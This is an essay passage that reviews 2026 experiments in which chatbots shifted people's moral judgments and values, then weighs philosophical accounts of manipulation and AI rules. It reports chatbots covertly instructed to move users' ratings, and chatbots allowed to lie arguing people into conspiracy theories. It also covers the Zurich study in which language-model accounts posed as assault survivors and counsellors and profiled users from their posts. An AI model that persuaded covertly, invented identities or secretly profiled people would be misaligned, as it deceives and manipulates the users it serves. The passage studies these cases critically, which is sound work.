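Conversations with AI can correct beliefs about conspiracies, and three papers from 2026 tested whether they can also change moral judgments or values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the most striking claim, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate short descriptions of wrongdoing from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

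Each participant rated eight cases. After rating each of four cases, they discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. After each of the other four, they talked to a chatbot about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. They then rated the same case again, and 47 participants rated the cases a third time about two weeks later.

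| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for severity (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's "core moral values" without their noticing, and that the changes lasted.

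The first difficulty is that the chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency if their first rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5 (it chose at random if the rating was exactly 5). Ratings also tend to drift that way by themselves, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Suppose a woman's settled view of the manager is a 6, but her answer varies by a point or so with her mood. If she happens to say 7, she will probably give a lower number next time, even if nobody talks to her.

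The main measure of persuasion makes the problem worse. In cases the chatbot discussed, a fall from 7 to 6 counted as persuasion and scored about +0.14. In the other cases, the same fall scored −0.14 and any rise scored as positive. Regression would therefore raise the average for the discussed cases, while rises and falls in the other cases would partly cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by comparing the discussed cases with other cases that people had rated on the same side of 5. Right after the conversation, only the ratings of the discussed cases had changed, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. Two weeks later, the other cases that had started above 5 had fallen too, while the discussed ones had stayed about where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two groups had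 narrowed, and some of the drop measured at two weeks would probably have happened without the chatbot. This undermines the paper's suggestion that the effect grew stronger with time, at least for leniency.

The claim that people were unaware of the influence is weaker still. Teng and colleagues inferred it because people found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone who is plainly trying to change their minds, and they can find a conversation about cats convincing. The researchers could have checked whether participants noticed the influence by asking what they thought the chatbot was trying to do. Whether people notice concealed influence is only part of what determines whether it is manipulation.

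The chatbot's instructions also make it doubtful that values changed. It was told to lower ratings by bringing up mitigating circumstances, such as the wrongdoer's motives, pressure from the situation, missing information and whether the damage could be undone. To raise ratings, it was to mention foreseeable harm and the alternatives the person had ignored. The cases were only a sentence long, so participants had to fill in the rest. Someone who had assumed that the manager was greedy might now imagine that his own boss had forced him to promote his relative, and so judge him less harshly while caring just as much about fairness.

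The chatbot could also lead the same person to judge one case more leniently and another more harshly. That would fit a change in how she saw each case better than a change in one of her values. Asking participants to rate new cases of favouritism afterwards would have been a better test of whether their values had changed.

In Broockman and Kalla's research, conversations with human canvassers had effects that lasted for months. Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. But conformity is a poor comparison, because people who conform adjust to what others think without hearing their reasons.

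### Chatbots with moral principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to change people's general moral views rather than their ratings of particular cases. They built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from *deontological* principles, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would do more good than harm, and the other from *utilitarian* principles, which judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being.

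They measured people's own inclinations with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In half of the dilemmas the harm does more good than bad, so the two approaches disagree, and in the other half it doesn't, so both reject it. The method, which Conway and Gawronski developed, assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability *U*. When she doesn't, she follows a rule against harm with probability *D*. She then rejects the harmful act with these probabilities:

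when the harm does less good than bad: *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

when the harm does more good than bad: (1 − *U*) × *D*

*U* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the acts do less good than bad, minus the share they reject when the acts do more good than bad. *D* is the second share divided by (1 − *U*). Suppose a woman rejects nine of ten acts that do less good than bad and six of ten that do more good than bad. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her *D* is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If she later rejects only three of the second ten but still nine of the first, her *U* rises to 0.6 and her *D* falls to 0.75. She has become much more willing to judge by consequences and only slightly less attached to the rule.

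In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed each one with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Among those who talked to the deontological chatbot, the deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60, about one standard deviation, and was still 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot, the utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and then fell to 0.44. About 70% to 80% of the change remained after the two weeks.

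This experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, but practice alone can't easily explain why the two groups moved in different directions. A bigger weakness is that people saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so two weeks later they may have remembered their earlier decisions without applying the principle to anything new.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group with no chatbot and then asked everyone about 11 policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss. This is closer to how the stove ban tested Ben. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot made people less favourable to new policies by strengthening their deontological inclinations. This held for policies as different as freedom to have an abortion and compulsory military service. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

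Lyu and colleagues think that people with stronger deontological inclinations avoid endorsing changes that might violate a moral rule. But the result comes from a mediation analysis, which combines the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations with the association between those inclinations and their views on policy. Because the researchers could randomly assign only the chatbots, other traits could explain that association. People who firmly reject harm may also be more religious or more wary of government, which could be why they dislike the policies.

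A person's utilitarian score can rise without her values changing. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes reject a harmful act because they doubt it would have the promised result. If a chatbot convinces a woman that killing one person really will save five, she may approve of the killing without caring more about the total number of lives saved. She may also have found the chatbot's arguments for its principles convincing, in which case she was responding to reasons.

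### Values for the next ten minutes

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured people's values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, most participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. A comparison group instead read a fixed, AI-written summary of the dilemma.

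After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various goals, using a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. The adjusted scores are much like the weights in Ben's case. The researchers then compared values that serve a person's own interests, such as achievement and independence, with values that concern other people and social order.

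After talking to any of the three models, people gave more priority to their own interests than the comparison group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). This was mainly because they gave more importance to achievement and power. Their unadjusted ratings of concern for others changed little. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may have come from the extra time spent thinking.

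By the end of the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared, ranging from −0.06 to +0.08 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations briefly changed which values were active in people's minds but did not change their lasting priorities. A brief change could still matter to someone who accepts the job before the effect wears off.

This effect vanished within a single session, while the effects in the other two experiments lasted for two weeks. Two differences may explain this. The chatbots in those experiments argued for a position, while these models were only supposed to help people think. Teng and Lyu and their colleagues also asked about the same cases again, so people could recall their earlier answers or the reasons they had heard, whereas Rahman and colleagues used different questions each time, about goals that apply to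 much more than one case.

Deliberate attempts to change values can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, designed to get people to convince themselves that caring for others matters. Its effects on people's reported values were still detectable four weeks later.

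## When persuasion becomes manipulation

Teng and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to change people's moral judgments, and it did so by raising considerations that a fair judge would want to hear, such as the pressure a wrongdoer was under. It is unclear whether this was manipulation, because people weren't told about the instruction, but the considerations were relevant to their judgments.

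Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but this distinction doesn't define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes charm, exaggeration, nagging, sulking and making someone doubt her own judgment among the tactics that people call manipulative. It is hard to say what these tactics have in common.

### Getting round a person's reason

Hardly any real manipulative tactic bypasses reason, although bypassing reason is a common account of what makes influence manipulative. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without their noticing it would be a clear case. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) instead imagines a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. His plan works only because the voters reason about what they hear, inferring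 that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. People who offer reasons or make threats usually do so openly, so their target can take the influence into account. Someone who later discovers a hidden influence feels played.

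Many manipulative tactics are obvious, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that people who use guilt or temptation openly have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. That may be true of a guilt trip disguised as concern for the family, but the teenager isn't trying to hide anything. Sulking can also be hard to ignore even when you know it's aimed at you.

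Defining manipulation instead as any influence that isn't rational would cover far too much. An appeal to the Golden Rule, for example, often works through feelings more than facts, and it would be odd to accuse every parent who asks "How would you like it if she did that to you?" of manipulating a child. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds that people smile at clerks and dress smartly for job interviews. Both are attempts to influence someone without giving reasons, and normally nobody objects.

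Influence can also give people reasons without stating them. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) describes a film of factory farming with almost no narration. Viewers who turn against factory farming because of what they see are responding as rationally as people who read an argument against it.

A defender of the account could count fitting emotions as part of reason. Pity for the animals would then be acceptable if they do suffer and the farm is typical. But we would still need a way to tell which emotions are fitting, which is most of what we wanted the account to explain.

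### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a person's attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does most of this to Othello, convincing him that his faithful wife has betrayed him and making him intensely jealous.

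Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's standards to decide whether an influence is manipulative, while other philosophers prefer objective ones. Suppose a man wrongly believes that a vaccine is deadly and frightens his sister out of having it. Her fear is fitting by his standards, so on Noggle's account he hasn't manipulated her. If objective standards apply, perhaps he has, because her fear is misplaced.

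Emotional blackmail is a problem for either version. Suppose Ana tells Ben that she will stop speaking to him if he opposes the congestion charge. She means it, and he knows it. He may give in without any false belief or misplaced emotion.

Manipulation can be a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who agrees to take a drug only because her doctor has made it clear that he will be upset if she refuses. But Iago manipulates Othello without this kind of pressure. Some pressure also seems innocent. A friend who truthfully says she will be hurt if you miss her wedding puts pressure on you to go, but she is also telling you something you would want to know.

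Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore say only that it is one form of manipulation. That doesn't explain why we use the same word for Iago and the nagging teenager. Noggle has more recently argued that both lead people into mistakes. Iago causes a mistaken belief, while the teenager gets the parent to act against his better judgment. This fits a parent who buys the phone while still thinking he shouldn't. But a tired parent might sensibly decide that buying the phone is worth it for a quiet house. If the teenager has manipulated him too, manipulation doesn't require a mistake.

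### Good reasons used as levers

Gorin argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. If you later read about his plan in his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

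In another example, a politician cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well and wins. Even if these policies are the right ones, so that voters have good reasons to support them, Gorin thinks she has manipulated the voters, because she chose the reasons she gave them only for their power to win votes.

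These examples show that a sound argument can still be manipulative. They are weaker evidence that the choice of reasons makes it so, because both people also conceal something important. Most of the politician's voters oppose her environmental policies and might have voted differently if they had known her plans.

Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo similarly holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their own reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. He thinks this is wrong because it turns a person's own ability to deliberate into a tool for the manipulator's ends.

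Both accounts depend on which reasons count, and Williams and McDowell disagree about that. If Owen Wingrave's family shamed him into joining the army, whether they interfered with his response to his reasons would depend on whether family honour was one of those reasons.

Manipulation may have no single definition. Cohen thinks it is a matter of degree, and that cases resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. For practical purposes, Anne Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence led someone to complain and whether that feature is a problem. Even if it is, the influence may still be justified. A friend who plays on a woman's guilt to stop her returning to an abusive partner has arguably manipulated her, but many people would think he was right to do it if nothing better would work.

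### Honest and dishonest versions of the same method

Ana could misuse each of the methods she has tried on Ben:

- **Evidence.** She shows him a study which found that most low earners would gain from the charge. She leaves out an equally good one which found that night-shift cleaners would lose heavily. She sincerely believes the charge is fair overall.
- **A value he holds.** She says the charge will protect his children's lungs, though she knows it will send more traffic past their school.
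- **Consistency.** She gets him to sign a petition for the school ban without mentioning that it also commits him to restricting driving wherever this would clean the air. She later reads it out in front of the neighbours and calls him a hypocrite.
- **Experience.** She takes him cycling on the one day of the year when a closed motorway sends hundreds of lorries down the main road, and lets him think this is normal.

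The table applies the main accounts to these cases, treating Ben's trust in Ana as a weakness that she exploits.

| What Ana does | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Failure to track reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the second study | Yes | Unclear, since she thinks his conclusion will be true | No | Yes, if she picked the study for its effect |
| Makes the false claim about his children | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
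| Manufactures the contradiction | Yes, until she reads out the petition | Yes | Yes, in front of the neighbours | Yes |
| Stages the bike ride | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each method also has an honest version. Ana could invite Ben to cycle on an ordinary day and tell him she hopes it will make him care more about the air. The ride might raise the weight he gives clean air from 1 to 9 without any argument, and it is hard to see how that would be manipulation. If she leaves out the second study, she changes only his beliefs, yet three of the four accounts give at least some reason to object.

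Therefore, neither the distinction between changing beliefs and changing values nor Stevenson's distinction between reasons and emotional appeals separates persuasion from manipulation.

Manipulated values may still be harder to detect than manipulated beliefs. If Ben comes to believe that the charge will clean the air by his children's school, he can check whether it does. But he can't measure whether clean air deserves a weight of 9. He can only ask how he came to care so much about it, and whether the road he cycled along was a fair sample.

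### True evidence from one side

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls cases like the missing study *rational manipulation*. The speaker believes her conclusion and says nothing false, but she leaves out a fact that her listener would probably count against it, because she thinks the fact would mislead him. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. In Breakey's example, a woman defending abortion doesn't mention some facts of fetal development because she thinks the man she is talking to would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

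The listener's expectations matter a great deal. Suppose ten equally good studies have tested whether the charge would be fair to low earners, and six found that it would. Each study had a 60% chance of finding it fair if it is fair, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Ben starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the charge is fair.

| What Ben learns | His probability that the charge is fair |
|---|---|
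| Four favourable studies, which he thinks are the only ones | 84% |
| All ten studies | 69% |
| Four favourable studies, knowing that Ana has ten and would show him four favourable ones if she could | 60% |

In the first case, everything Ana tells Ben about the studies is true, but he ends up much surer than the full evidence would make him. In the last case, he allows for her having selected the studies. She had a 95% chance of finding four favourable studies if the charge is fair and a 62% chance if it isn't, so seeing them is only weak evidence that it is fair. He ends up less convinced than if she had shown him everything. Her selection helps her only while he doesn't know about it, which is why Breakey says that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test".

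Leaving out evidence is often acceptable. Judges tell jurors that they won't hear some kinds of evidence, and customers expect a salesperson to praise the product. A speaker with five minutes has to choose her best points, and a scientist needn't bring up every conspiracy theory. Breakey finds other cases less clear. A man buying a car from his best friend, for instance, may expect more frankness than other customers get.

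Ben had no reason to think that any studies were missing, so his responsibility for his own beliefs doesn't excuse leaving them out. A liar could also argue that the person he deceived could have checked.

A better defence is that Ana has brought Ben to a true belief, which may matter more than how he reached it. Breakey allows for this in rare emergencies, but he points out that Ben may give up the belief and stop trusting Ana when he finds the missing study. McKenna makes a similar point against Stephen John, who has argued that climate scientists are sometimes justified in leaving out complications that would confuse people. Many people who doubt scientists already suspect them of hiding things, and each omission they discover gives them more reason to. Ana may also be wrong about the charge, and if she hides the strongest objection from Ben, she won't hear what he thinks of it.

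### Sound arguments that still wrong people

McKenna discusses a definition of rational persuasion by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. On this definition, a speaker rationally persuades someone if she changes his attitude only by giving him reasons, he changes it because of those reasons, and she intended all of this. Mitchell and Douglas argue that such persuasion can still be wrong in several ways.

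A speaker can use true statements to lead someone to a false conclusion. Suppose a man asks whether a shop is open, and a woman who has just seen that it is closed wants him to think otherwise. She tells him, truthfully, that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window confirms this, and that nobody has mentioned a change. Similarly, a politician can tell each audience only about the policies it will like. A speaker may also have no business arguing at all, as when an acquaintance gives a newly pregnant woman unrequested arguments about whether to have an abortion.

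McKenna takes a similar example from George Tsai, in which a father bombards his daughter with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, but he gives her no time to think about the choice for herself, and a father's arguments are harder to set aside than a stranger's. This seems wrong and disrespectful, but it looks more like intrusion than manipulation, since he hides nothing and his reasons are relevant.

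Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, accepts that rational persuasion can do harm but explains the harm differently. In one example, someone looking online for a healthier diet finds two camps, each citing real studies about a different blood measure. She can't judge which measure matters more, so she may be won over by whichever camp she hears first. Marin blames online platforms that encourage people to trust their own reasoning on questions that need expertise, and thinks the dieter should stay undecided and follow her doctor's advice.

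This advice is sensible for cholesterol, but it doesn't explain the man's mistake about the shop's opening hours. Anyone can understand opening hours, and he went wrong because someone set out to mislead him. The advice is also less useful for disputes about values. An engineer can tell Ben how much the charge would clean the air, but Ben can't rely on an expert to tell him how much to care about cleaner air.

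### Persuasive definitions

Speakers can also influence values by changing what a word refers to. In one of Stevenson's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man says that a friend lacks culture. The friend has had little schooling, makes grammatical mistakes and mentions only obvious books. A companion admits all this but replies that, in the "true and full sense" of the word, culture means imaginative sensitivity and originality, and their friend has plenty of both.

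Stevenson called this a *persuasive definition*, one that gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotional force largely unchanged. The companion wants the admiration that goes with the word "culture" to attach to imagination instead of grammar. He isn't reporting how people use the word. Stevenson thought that such definitions were central to much moral reform, both good and bad.

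Ana might tell Ben that real freedom to drive means getting where you want to go, rather than sitting in a traffic jam without paying. If he accepts this, he will believe that the charge increases his freedom. The effect he believes it has on his freedom goes from −1 to +1, and his support rises from −8 to 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. Yet he may have learned nothing about the charge, and Ana hasn't persuaded him to care more about anything.

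Ben can check whether the definition has misled him by replacing the word with each of the two things it might mean, driving without paying and reaching his destination quickly. If he cared about getting there quickly all along, the definition has helped him understand his own values. If he mostly cares about not being charged, it has moved his weight of 5 onto something he values much less.

A persuasive definition is easier to resist than leaving out a study, because Ben can hear the definition and say it isn't what he means by freedom. He would find this harder if a campaign had repeated the new meaning for years, until hardly anyone remembered the old one.

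### MacIntyre's charge against emotivism

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that emotivism, Stevenson's general theory of ethics, left no room for a distinction between manipulation and honest argument. He defined emotivism as the view that moral judgments are nothing but expressions of preference, attitude or feeling. If so, someone who tells another person what he ought to do is only trying to bring that person's preferences into line with her own.

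MacIntyre thought that emotivism was false but that many modern people live as though it were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* gives his example of abortion, where each side reasons correctly from its own premises but cannot establish them to the other's satisfaction. In his view, people who share no idea of what is good for human beings can't really reason about morality, so they can only work on each other's emotions.

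That last step is hasty, because evidence changed Ben's mind about low earners even though he and Ana had never agreed on what makes a good life. Stevenson also held that moral words usually have descriptive meaning as well as emotional force, and that changes in belief often change attitudes.

The best reply to the main charge against emotivism follows Stevenson's answer to the philosopher Richard Brandt. Brandt had complained that, for an emotivist, a man's fear of being thrown out of his club is as relevant to his opinion of socialised medicine as anything else that sways him. Stevenson answered that calling a reason irrelevant is a moral judgment about how people should reach their opinions. His theory described such judgments without making any, but an emotivist could still make them.

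An emotivist can likewise condemn Ana for staging the bike ride and cite facts in support. She hid from Ben that the motorway was closed, and the ride would have had the same effect on him even if the road were clean on all other days of the year. These facts distinguish the staged ride from an honest one, whichever account of moral judgments is correct.

MacIntyre could respond that, for an emotivist, condemning manipulation just expresses another preference. But emotivism implies the same about condemning murder, and nobody concludes that emotivists can't tell murder from other deaths. His objection is to emotivism as a whole. It has some force here, because an emotivist who says that manipulators cause unfitting emotions still has to explain what makes an emotion fitting.

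### Three practical tests

A person deciding how to argue with a neighbour can use simpler questions than these accounts offer. One, Breakey's sunlight test, is whether the influence would still work if the other person knew about it. This test detects the missing study and the staged ride but misses nagging, which works in the open. Moral reframing can pass if Ana can say, "I'm telling you about the fumes because I know how much you worry about the children," and her claim about the fumes is true. She would also pass with Ruth if she admitted that she doesn't believe in God.

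Another test for manipulation is whether the method would work equally well for a false conclusion. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander called logical debate an *asymmetric weapon* because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric because they favour whoever is stronger or more eloquent, whether or not they are right. Nagging fails this test, since a teenager can nag just as well for a phone he doesn't need.

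Argument favors truth less than Alexander hoped, at least over a single conversation. When Costello and colleagues allowed a chatbot to lie, it could argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Requiring every part of a message to help true claims more than false ones is also too strict, because that would rule out a pleasant voice, which helps both equally.

The test also applies to values, even though the weight someone gives a value can't be false. We can ask whether the method's effect depends on the facts the value is about. If the air along the main road were usually clean, an honest ride there would do little to make Ben worry about fumes, but the staged ride would still worry him.

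Another test is whether the other person can answer back. Ben can dispute a definition or point out that a school differs from a main road. Someone who sees a poster for two seconds has little chance to reply. This test shows what is valuable about conversation, but on its own it is the weakest of the three, because nobody can answer a point that the speaker has hidden. The daughter whose father wants her to study law can answer him and may still feel that he has taken over her decision.

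### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran a persuasion experiment on r/ChangeMyView, the forum that Freeborn and colleagues later studied. They used language models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people. One account posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a model to infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

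The forum's rules required people to disclose comments written by AI. In April 2025, after hearing from the researchers, the moderators told members about the experiment. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". After an outcry, they decided not to publish the results.

By the researchers' own account, the study could not have worked if they had disclosed their use of AI. Some of the arguments might still have persuaded people, since chatbots have changed people's minds about conspiracy theories without hiding that they were AI. But the invented lives would not have, because a reader who learns that the counsellor doesn't exist has no reason to give her experience any weight.

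The method would also have worked for false conclusions. The forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster's view, so the accounts argued against whatever the poster believed, and a model can invent personal experience to support any position. Human commenters must also take the opposite side, and some presumably lie about their lives, but they can't invent a new life story for every thread within seconds.

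The strongest point in the researchers' favour is that the forum's users had asked strangers to argue with them and could dispute any argument in public. But they couldn't usefully question a supposed counsellor about patients she had never had, and those whose old posts a model had searched didn't know it was using a profile of them. Users had agreed to hear arguments from other people under the forum's rules, but not to be deceived or secretly profiled.

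Not all the comments should be called manipulation. A comment that made a good argument and claimed no false identity hid only who wrote it. That broke the rules and misled readers about whom they were talking to, but they could still assess the argument for themselves. The comments with invented experiences gave readers false evidence, which makes them manipulative on the hidden-influence, trickery and reasons accounts.

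### Rules for AI systems

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. It also rules out creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. Claude may still write a persuasive essay when someone asks for one, because the reader knows it is meant to persuade. These rules set an aim for training but can't guarantee the result. Other developers may train for persuasiveness itself, which tended to make models less accurate in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

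Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans systems that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. A chatbot that invented a sick child to win Ben's vote for the congestion charge would be manipulating him on most of the philosophers' accounts. But it would probably not break Article 5, because it would be hard to show that the vote had done anyone significant harm.
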